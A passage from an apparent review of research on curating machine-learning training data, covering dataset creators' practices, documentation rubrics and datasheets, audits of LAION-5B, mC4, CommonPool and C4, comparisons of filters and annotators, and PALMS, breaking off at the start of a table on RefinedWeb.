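The work at ICPSR resembles what archival theorists recommend, but its curators prepare data for researchers. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who make datasets for machine learning. They asked them to describe a dataset's path from the first idea through collection, labelling and cleaning to its use and maintenance after release. One reason for the interviews, according to Knowing Machines, the research project that hosts them, was that very little research had focused on dataset creators.

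Orr and Crawford identify four challenges for dataset creators. Creators have to weigh the benefits of a larger dataset against its drawbacks, they have limited resources, they rely on shortcuts to compile a dataset and judge its quality, and they are ambivalent about how far they are accountable for it. The first three are related, because a creator who wants scale but lacks staff will look for quick ways to gather and check data. A trained curator would want to spend more time on the checking. At ICPSR, curators spent more hours on quality checks than on any other task.

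The finding about accountability has some independent support. Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise a review of the social impact statements that researchers attached to their 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Dataset creators who wrote such statements tended to feel unable to control malicious use of their work, and they usually assigned the job of preventing harm to other practitioners. The harms will go unaddressed if a dataset's users assume that its creators have already dealt with them.

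*Building Better Datasets* (2024), a companion paper, collects the creators' advice in seven recommendations on matters such as ensuring quality and diversity, learning from mistakes and stating clearly what a dataset is for. Privacy, copyright and consent remain open problems. The advice is useful because it comes from experience, including failures, but it reflects what practitioners believe to be good practice. Nobody tested whether datasets made this way do less harm. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) also draws on interviews, which its team coded for recurring themes, so it has the same strengths and limits.

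These studies include little that is specific to the people who assemble pretraining data for language models. Marin's engineers have described their pipeline in detail, but this is the project's own account, not an outside researcher's. For *Data Work in Memory Institutions*, Sinha, Acker and Li (2025) interviewed 15 information professionals at 12 libraries, archives and museums about Wikidata, an open database related to Wikipedia. Search engines and language models are among the technologies that reuse its contents.

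Some of the institutions upload records to Wikidata, some download records to improve their own catalogues, and some do both. Uploading gives trained archivists and librarians a way to influence what language models learn without working for an AI developer. Many of them count their contributions, but Sinha and colleagues say that the effect on the systems that reuse the data is unclear. The contributions are mostly facts about things such as books, authors and file formats, so they may make a model more accurate but can't remove harmful material from the rest of its training data.

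### Low status, low pay and the quality of data

Almost all of these researchers report that data work has low status. The practitioners in Sambasivan and colleagues' study said new models bring publications, prestige and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track and seldom rewarded. Clients expected "magic" and were reluctant to pay for careful collection or labelling. Courses reinforce the pattern by teaching students to build models with small, clean datasets. Yet 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared for it.

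*Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), an analysis of how computer vision researchers describe their datasets, concludes that they value model work at the expense of data work, and efficiency at the expense of care. This supports the interview findings with evidence that doesn't depend on what practitioners choose to tell an interviewer.

Professional curators have a similar problem, because users see a tidy dataset but not the work behind it. One project manager at ICPSR thought that colleagues mistook curation for simple lines of code, when it can be complicated and take skill. Thomer and colleagues argue that this invisibility makes it harder for curators to get a promotion or a raise, though they give no pay figures. ICPSR's curators typically hold entry-level posts, although Thomer and colleagues note that this is not the case at every archive. The logs made the work more visible by recording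 everything curators did, but some curators felt that this let their managers watch them too closely.

Pay matters more immediately to the people who collect data in the field. The founder of an Indian health start-up told Sambasivan and colleagues about a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month and collected good data at first, but stopped making the effort because the salary never rose. Developers often add data collection to the duties of nurses, farmers or patrollers without paying them enough extra for it. Eight of the 14 practitioners working in Africa reported cascades caused by conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. The numbers are small, but many of the African teams depended on field partners for data that American teams could get from existing sources.

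Higher pay alone doesn't ensure good data. Practitioners said that some field workers fabricated data when they were unpaid, and that some did so when they were paid for each task. High payments sometimes led to too many samples of one kind, which skewed the dataset. Training was rare but seemed to help. One healthcare researcher in India gave field partners a live indicator of data quality and reported that it improved.

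Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed engineers, founders and researchers but no field workers, so these accounts give only one side of the relationship. A nurse might explain a short recording differently from the developer who had to discard it. The accounts are good evidence that status and pay affect data quality, but they don't show how much harm a developer would prevent by spending more to improve either.

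### Scoring datasets by a curator's standards

Interviews depend on memory and candour. Bhardwaj and colleagues at the University of Toronto instead examined what dataset creators had written down. They turned the principles of archivists and curators into a rubric with 19 dimensions, which cover a dataset's purpose, ethics, construction, quality and management. On each dimension, raters decide whether the documentation passes a minimum standard, then rate how far it meets a standard of excellence as full, partial or none.

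Bhardwaj and colleagues randomly selected 25 datasets from NeurIPS, and three team members rated each one. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.45 (only fair) for one dataset to 0.89 (excellent) for another. Disagreements fell from 32% in a training round to 25%, 23% and finally 7%.

Improvements to the rubric may not explain all of the fall in disagreement. The team revised the rubric after each round, but the raters were also getting more practice, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two effects. The steepest drop, from 23% to 7%, came in the last round, when the raters also read each other's evaluations and could change their own. Discussion is a sensible way to reach a considered rating, but the final figure doesn't show that strangers using the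 rubric independently would agree as often.

The raters' mistakes show how hard it is to transfer curatorial expertise to another field. On one dataset, the three raters gave "none", "partial" and "full" for reliability, one of the team's "false friends", because two of them had judged the maintenance plans, as an engineer would. A collection of captioned photographs with a permanent web address and regular backups would be reliable in the engineer's sense, but not in the curator's if half the captions described the wrong photograph. Because both fields use the same word, each rater could apply a familiar meaning without noticing that another one existed.

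Clearer definitions can fix that kind of error, but some other disagreements were more fundamental. One dataset's discussion of ethics satisfied one rater fully, another partly and the third not at all. Raters also disagreed about how much technical detail to check and how much of a dataset's history its creators should have to document. They were unsure whether to judge the integrity of the data as collected, the processing or the finished dataset.

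*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 60 datasets, including the original 25, so the two studies are not independent. The revised rubric had 18 elements and no longer included integrity. For the final round, the team selected 30 new datasets, ten from each year from 2021 to 2023, and two reviewers rated each one. The best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. At the standard of excellence, the best dataset earned full marks on half the elements, and two datasets earned full marks on none.

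Creators did best on the topics that a conference paper normally explains. Every dataset met the minimum standard for purpose, suitability and reliability. Creators could meet the minimum for reliability just by describing what the data represented, but many fell short of excellence because nobody else could check the description, as when a dataset consisted of screen captures from videos that others could not view.

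The weakest elements were "context awareness" and "environmental footprint", which no dataset passed. The first required creators to state how their own position and outlook had shaped the data, and the second required them to quantify the environmental impact of making it. Neither result has much bearing on whether a model trained on the data would harm anyone. The ethics result is more relevant, with fewer than 20% of papers earning even partial marks at the standard of excellence. Discussion of ethics tended to stop at what the conference's checklist required.

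Documentation did not improve over the three years, even though NeurIPS added requirements. The median dataset passed 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. With only ten datasets a year, the decline could be due to chance.

The larger limitation is that the reviewers rated documents and trained no models, so the ratings can't show whether better-documented data produces safer models. A carefully documented dataset of a million abusive messages could score higher than a harmless dataset with no documentation. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that documentation can turn into box-ticking and that real curation may be more complex than the paperwork suggests.

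Evaluations with this method took about an hour each on average in the later rounds. At that rate, one trained reviewer could assess the documentation of all 152 datasets in Marin's collection in less than four weeks. The reviewer would learn which datasets came with an adequate account of their origins, but not what the documents in them contained.

### Whether datasheets change what people do

Better documentation can reduce harm only if someone acts on it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard set of questions for dataset creators to answer. It recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems while they can still change their plans. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, which creators could give without thinking. People deciding whether to use the dataset can then read the answers to learn what it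 contains and what it is for.

Creators have followed this advice unevenly. Of the 25 datasets in the first Toronto study, six had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 had one, but the team found limitations that made these documents less complete and less useful. Some creators had altered the standard template and left out essential details, and some made claims that outsiders could not verify. In the final round of the later study, the number of datasets with structured documentation fell from eight of ten in 2021 to five of ten in 2023, but these samples are too small to establish a trend.

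Anecdotal evidence indicates that records change what users do with data. Sambasivan and colleagues describe an aquaculture team that had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so it planned its curation in advance and took detailed field notes. When a problem later appeared in the data, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped to explain it and saved a large part of the dataset. A researcher working on criminal justice in India had to reject potentially relevant data because information about it was missing. Neither practitioner said that documentation had prevented harm.

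Karen Boyd's 2021 study directly addresses the effect of datasheets, and its title gives the result: "Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data". That would be an important first step, since engineers can't correct a problem they haven't noticed. But noticing a problem may not lead them to remove documents, choose another dataset or abandon a project, particularly in organisations that reward people for finishing models quickly.

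A fuller test would give two groups of engineers the same flawed dataset, but give only one group a datasheet, and have each group prepare the data and train a model. Researchers would compare the prepared datasets and the models' behaviour. The result would depend heavily on who wrote the datasheet. If the poaching team had written one before speaking to the patrollers, they could have described the recorded attacks accurately without warning readers that most attacks were missing.

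## Audits of what training sets contain and what filters remove

Auditors examine the dataset itself rather than rely on a datasheet, usually after someone else has published the dataset, and count what it contains or what a filter removed. Their results are mostly evidence about whether curators' decisions change the data, the second link in the case for expertise. Few developers of commercial models publish their training data, so the best-documented faults are in datasets from organisations that let outsiders examine them.

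### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 for training models that connect images with text. LAION collected links to images from Common Crawl, along with the text attached to each image. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each text fitted its image, and kept the pairs that fitted. This left about 5.85 billion links. LAION did not distribute the images, so users had to download them from the original websites.

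404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew they might scrape child sexual abuse material. LAION says it ran filters for illegal content before releasing the dataset. It also used a classifier to tag sexual images so that users could extract a safer subset. But in its release announcement, LAION called the dataset "uncurated" and warned that harmful content might remain even in that subset.

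*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that 1,008 of the links in LAION-5B led to images that were, or probably were, child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. His team identified the images by hashing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files always produce the same code. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a researcher can search for matches without opening the images. Hashing can't find an image that nobody has catalogued. The team also checked only part of the dataset, and SiliconANGLE concluded that the dataset probably contained thousands more such images.

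LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day it received the report. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings only a day before publication, and from journalists, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. LAION then spent eight months checking the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and about 3,000 more from Thiel. The three sources produced 18, 1,129 and 1,714 matches respectively. LAION gives the total as 2,236 rather than 2,861, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

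The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only for abuse images that the two organisations knew about in July 2024, and many of those links were probably dead. Nobody knows how many uncatalogued abuse images the dataset linked to, but LAION calls the figure an upper bound and says that it refutes the larger estimates.

In August 2024, LAION published two cleaned versions under the name Re-LAION-5B. For the lighter one, besides the known links to abuse images, it removed entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious keywords in their text. These came to 65 million entries, or about 29,000 for every known link. For the stricter version, LAION lowered the score threshold and removed 176 million entries, about 3% of the original. Because LAION removed so many entries, people who hold an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing without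 learning which few thousand links led to abuse images.

LAION could not recall copies people had already downloaded, but it urged those people to delete the dataset or clean it themselves. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Developers had also trained models on the dataset, including Stable Diffusion, and the Stanford report advised them to withdraw such models where feasible. Runway, a partner of Stable Diffusion's developer, eventually removed version 1.5 from the Hugging Face website, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model, so the removal did not affect copies people already had.

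### Text in the wrong language

Some faults persist because nobody on the team can read the data. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 collections of text, each for a single language or language pair, from five public multilingual datasets. The volunteers sampled up to 100 lines from each collection and marked whether each line was real text in the right language. Where the dataset paired sentences with translations, they also marked whether the two sides matched. They found no usable lines in 15 of the collections, and less than half of the lines they checked were usable in 87.

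Much of the "Hawaiian" text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A model that learned to translate from such pairs could produce fluent translations with the wrong facts.

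These faults were more common in smaller languages, which helps explain why few people had reported them. In mC4, 72% of lines were usable when the audited languages were weighted equally, and 93% when they were weighted by size. Eight large languages supply more than 63% of mC4's sentences and have almost no errors, so anyone who sampled the whole dataset at random would mostly see good text. Developers had also tested these datasets mainly on the larger languages.

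Kreutzer and colleagues tried to clean one dataset, CCAligned, with an automatic language classifier. In collections that were less than half usable, median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, with a 77.5% loss in recall. For Lingala, a language of central Africa, the usable share of the text rose from 8% to 80%, but the classifier discarded half the good sentences. That left about 3,000 sentences, probably too few to train a model.

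### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its creators called the presence of sensitive data "highly likely" in the datasheet, and they used a face detector so that the download script could blur faces.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs. They used software to flag possible names, card numbers and identity numbers in captions and in text within images. Because the software made many mistakes, they examined flagged images by eye. They found credit cards, driving licences, social security numbers and passports, including a child's. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

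Their most careful count was of résumés. A keyword search found 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. They counted a résumé as belonging to a real person only if it shared at least three details with a public profile or news report, and 168 did. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 real people's résumés, allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, since many real people have no public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability or a criminal record. Others gave details of people other than the applicant, such as referees and children.

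Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's face blurring by running a commercial Amazon face detector on 100,000 random samples. Amazon's detector found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. This implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. Most of the faces were very small, so many of the people would be hard to recognise. CommonPool's creators had compared the two detectors and knew that theirs had lower recall (90.5% against 93.8%). They also let users turn the blurring off and published the position of every detected face, which would help anyone trying to extract the faces.

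### Checks that would have caught these faults

Each of these faults corresponds to a routine check, which the table places at a stage of the DCC lifecycle.

| Fault | Check | Stage | What the check would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Compare image hashes with the lists kept by child protection organisations | Ingest, before publishing any links | Images that nobody has catalogued |
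| Unusable text in multilingual datasets | Read 100 lines in each language | Appraisal, before accepting each collection | Rare errors and subtle mistranslations |
| Identity documents and résumés in CommonPool | Search the text inside images, then review the results by hand | Preservation action, when curators clean and validate data | Documents without the expected keywords |
| Unblurred faces in CommonPool | Run a second detector on a random sample | Preservation action, after blurring | Faces that both detectors miss |

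Most of these checks require little training in curation. When volunteers who didn't speak a language judged whether lines from CCAligned were usable, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on average. Agreement fell to 66% when they had to choose among six categories, so speakers are still needed for finer judgements. Checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours. Even at two hours each, one person could check 100 lines from each of the 205 collections in about ten working weeks, and an engineer could have found the worst collections just by looking at the lines.

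The LAION case depended more on expertise, but the experts worked at child protection organisations and supplied their judgement as a list of hashes. LAION now says that filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that other developers obtain such lists. LAION's own classifier had already scored most of the matched images above 0.95 for sexual content. The dataset included these scores, but LAION left it to users to act on them. An archivist working under a written appraisal policy would have had to decide what to do with those entries before releasing them.

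The résumés in CommonPool pose a harder problem. Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 134 came from three image-hosting sites, so a curator who appraised sources might have noticed them. But excluding those sites would also remove many harmless pictures. A résumé on a public website isn't illegal, and whether it belongs in a training set depends on why its owner posted it, which software can't tell from the image. Trained judgement could matter more here than in detecting Twi, although Hong and colleagues didn't test whether a curator would have chosen better than CommonPool's creators.

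Reappraisal would also have helped. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked, and in 19% of those cases the website refused access. CommonPool still listed these links and their captions.

### Whose writing C4's blocklist removed

Removing documents can also introduce faults. The creators of C4, the English web dataset, discarded any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting obscenities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset without this step to see what it had removed.

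The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 427 for those that remained. Much of this difference may arise simply because a long document, such as a novel or a court judgment, has more chances to contain a listed word than a one-line insult does.

Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they tested, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to lead to removal. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removed documents in that small sample were therefore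 the kind the list was meant to remove. Those removed by mistake included discussions of same-sex marriage, perhaps because the list contained "sex".

The most widely cited risk of blocklists is that they remove minorities' writing. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets and American census data.

| Estimated dialect | Share of documents removed |
| --- | --- |
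| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

These labels are rough, since a model trained on tweets may mislabel longer web pages. But the gap is large, and labeling errors seem unlikely to account for all of it.

C4 would have contained very little African American English even without the blocklist. Such documents make up 0.07% of the finished dataset, and restoring the 42% that the blocklist removed would raise their share to only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage came from the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model's errors. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data, but following that advice would not by itself give a model much more of this writing to learn from.

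### Seven filters compared

A developer who gives up blocklists still has to choose another method. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 reports on language models and datasets, the newest from late 2024, and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data:

- use only established sources such as Wikipedia
- select pages by an outside signal, such as votes on Reddit
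- keep documents that resemble high-quality text
- remove text that a toxicity classifier flags
- apply rules, such as word lists
- block particular web addresses
- involve people, for example by having language communities nominate websites
- filter under an internal safety policy

The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering strategy. Reports that did mention one often gave too little detail to reproduce it. Gemma's report, for example, described its filtering in one short paragraph.

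Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each of about 103,000 documents. They used software to find people's names in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata. "Post-colonial" is their term for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in the West such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

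| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
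| Quality filter modelled on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible in training data. The evidence is uneven, since the gap is wide for C4's word list and two of the classifiers but is only about four mentions per sample for Perspective, out of some 22,000 mentions of Western women.

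The two quality filters had the opposite effect and removed more men. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters don't reliably remove harmful text, so the loss of men can't be a side effect of detecting harm. Their point about the cause is fair, but a developer may well use both kinds of filter and train the model on the text that remains.

The combined effect can be estimated from their figures. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. C4's word list alone lowers this to 21.2%, while the quality filter modelled on WebText raises it to 24.7%. If the filters act independently, applying both would raise women's share to about 24.4% but reduce the number of mentions of women by more than a third. Whether filtering made women less visible therefore depends on whether one counts their share of the mentions or the number.

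This estimate understates the real effect of the list, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's creators discarded whole documents. They also counted only people with entries in Wikidata, who are mostly Western men and unlikely to be typical of the people who appear on the web.

Losing mentions isn't always harmful, either. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad. They might leave a model with a less sexualised picture of women, but they would also leave fewer women in the data. A curator would have to decide which harm matters more for the model.

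The filters also flagged different text as harmful, so developers who choose a filter are also choosing a definition of harm, even if they see the choice as technical. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. C4's list mostly matched sexual words, while the HateBase list mostly matched terms linked to race or misogyny. However, one of the HateBase list's five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to", which often appears in harmless biographies.

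Quality filters did worse than nothing on this measure. The filter modelled on WebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the flagged share of the text rose by about a quarter. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about nine in ten of the flagged ones. (The paper gives 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text.)

### DALL-E 2 and the missing women

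When OpenAI built the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it removed sexual and violent images from the training data and then looked for side effects. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. According to The Decoder, the filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the dataset by 14% and of "man" by 6%. One likely reason is that more of the sexualised images on the web show women. The classifiers may also have been biased and removed harmless pictures of women.

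OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In a simplified example, a dataset has 1,000 images with "woman" in the caption and 1,000 with "man", and 860 and 940 remain after filtering. If each remaining image of a woman counts 1.16 times and each image of a man 1.06 times, both groups regain their original weight. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's actual weights reduced the change in frequency to about 1% for each word.

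The correction restored how often women appeared, but not the variety of images that the filter had removed, because 860 pictures stood in for 1,000. OpenAI aimed only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, which already favoured male executives.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that OpenAI loosened its filters on sexual and violent images for DALL-E 3, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI relied partly on other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse certain requests. The DALL-E 2 team's most useful contribution was to compare the data and the model's output before and after filtering. Any developer can make the same comparison if someone thinks to ask which groups a filter might affect.

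### From faults in data to effects on people

OpenAI could compare two models because it had trained both. Outside auditors usually can't afford to train models for comparison, so they look for correlations between a dataset's properties and the performance of existing models. Kreutzer and colleagues did this for 21 languages, using a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of usable sentences, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with their product, which estimates the number of usable sentences. This suggests that removing bad text helps less if it also removes much of the good text. But the languages also differed in other ways, and poor translations don't necessarily harm anyone.

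Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between C4 and ethnic bias in a model trained on it. They gave the model 294,000 questions that each made it choose between two ethnicities, for example by asking which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that this difference caused the model's bias. The model was also trained further on other data, which could have contributed.

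Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers believed the abuse images in LAION were probably helping image generators to produce harmful pictures, and that the images renewed the abuse of victims who appeared in them repeatedly. Testing the claim about generators would require comparing models trained with and without the images. The harm to victims requires no such test, since it occurs whenever someone downloads the pictures, even if nobody trains a model.

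Hong and colleagues note that a model won't necessarily reveal the personal details in its training data, although other researchers have extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators. A dataset can also expose private information without a model being involved. One person discovered that LAION-5B linked to their leaked medical records and asked for them to be removed. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for removing them, because LAION only supplied the links.

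## Comparisons of expert, crowd and machine judgement

Researchers can audit a filter to count what it removed, but to learn whether an expert would have removed something else, they have to give the same material to different judges. Most studies that do this come from hate-speech detection, where people label social media posts to train a classifier. Developers can use the same kind of classifier as a safety filter for training data, so it matters who supplied the labels.

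### Activists and crowd workers

Waseem made an early comparison in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016). Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled tweets as experts, and paid crowd workers labelled them as amateurs. The amateurs were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the experts' labels did better. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), which reviews this work, adds that the crowd workers agreed with each other less than the experts did. It suggests the reason is that people without training tend to spot keywords. If so, a filter trained on amateur labels would behave much like C4's blocklist.

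The result suggests that expertise helps, but it is hard to interpret. Waseem's experts were activists, so they differed from the crowd in their commitments as well as their knowledge. They may have agreed with each other because they understood hate speech better, or because people in the same movement make the same mistakes. A classifier trained on experts' labels also has an advantage if experts labelled the test tweets.

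Later projects have mostly tried to make ordinary annotators label more like experts. For *HateDay* (2024), researchers recruited 36 annotators, three for each language or country, and told them to follow detailed guidelines rather than their own opinions. Each annotator labelled 100 practice posts, and the team repeated the exercise until agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators then started on samples of 20,000 tweets. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators used a codebook based on Twitter's hateful conduct policy, and the team hid four known positive examples in every batch. If an annotator missed them, the team sent the whole batch back for relabelling.

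These procedures make labels more consistent. They also shift the decision about what counts as hateful from the annotators to the person who wrote the codebook, since annotators must apply it even when they disagree with it. Neither team's checks would detect a bad rule that annotators applied consistently.

### How beliefs and context change a label

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, showed how labels can be skewed when annotators lack context. They examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowd workers. In each, tweets that a dialect detector marked as African American English were more likely to have labels such as "offensive" or "abusive". The team then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives.

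| Training collection | Harmless label the classifier got wrong | African American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 tweets | Called "offensive" when it was not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Called "abusive" when it was not | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Using the first classifier as a filter would do a lot of damage. If 10% of the inoffensive text in a collection were in African American English and the rest were white-aligned, filtering at those rates would reduce the African American English share to about 6%.

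The team also ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets with three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet. Workers given no cue judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% with the dialect cue and 30.1% with the race cue.

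A line of context therefore changed the judgements of people with no special training. Curators routinely record who produced a document and in what setting, so the experiment gives some support to their methods, but less to hiring curators, because anyone can attach a dialect label. The experiment also does not prove that the new ratings were more accurate. Sap and colleagues point out that three-quarters of the workers were white, and that some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

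For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them anti-Black, and then answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly annotators endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57. Squaring that figure suggests that these beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in ratings. Annotators who thought hate speech harmful rated the posts as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist (−0.44). Race mattered less than belief, as Black annotators rated the posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5).

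In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post received six ratings. Annotators with racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less toxic, although fewer of the other associations were significant. Across the two studies, more conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic. Sap and colleagues also found that the Perspective classifier's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs.

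This complicates the case for experts, because a professional qualification doesn't remove a person's beliefs. Someone who hires experts to label offensive text has to consider what they know, what they believe and whom the text is about. But beliefs don't fully explain how people label, since Waseem's activists presumably thought hate speech very harmful yet applied the label less often than the crowd.

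All of these classifiers are now old. Sap and colleagues' 2019 models were much smaller and simpler than the language models developers now use as raters, so the 2019 error rates shouldn't be taken as current. Biased labels are still a problem, because a better classifier will reproduce them more faithfully.

### Eighty answers written by hand

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) had people write new text, whereas people in the hate-speech studies judged existing text. The two researchers, working at OpenAI, chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and ten on weaknesses they had seen in the model. A professional writer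 answered each question in 40 to 340 words, and the researchers checked the answers to the broad questions and edited them where necessary. The dataset totaled at most 27,200 words.

They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on these answers, and fine-tuned control copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. Human evaluators, who didn't know which model had produced which text, rated how well each output matched the written positions. The models trained on the 80 answers scored highest, and the largest improved most. Training on good prose also reduced toxicity, as scored by Perspective, but less than training on the purpose-written answers did. Most scores on ability tests stayed within 1% of the original model's.

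Not all of the changes were improvements. When asked to describe women, the original models tended to use words about motherhood and anatomy, along with a slur, while the new models tended to use "independent" but also "tomboy". For "Muslim", the largest new model no longer produced a word associated with Islamism, but its most common word was "heterosexual". Some smaller new models still referred to terrorism.

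PALMS shows that a dataset small enough for one person to read in an afternoon can change how a model tends to behave. This is good evidence for the third link in the argument, from data to model. It provides little support for the first link, because nobody compared the hired writer with a less skilled one, or the researchers' positions with those of an ethicist or a community group. The control dataset also consisted of passages rather than answers to questions, although the tests were questions. The evaluators worked from the researchers' own positions, so a high rating meant that the model had learned those positions, whatever their merits.

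Writing training data by hand has since become less common. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) notes that by 2024 NVIDIA was using language models to produce almost all of the data that shaped the behaviour of its Nemotron-4 340B model. In such projects, people mainly write instructions and check samples.

### Filtered web pages against chosen sources

The best-known evidence against human curation comes from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). Developers had assumed that a good language model needed "curated" sources, such as books and technical papers, as well as web pages. The team built a dataset from Common Crawl alone, using rules and strict removal of duplicates to discard nearly 90% of the original documents. They then trained identical models on this dataset and several others. The table gives average scores on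 six ability tests.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
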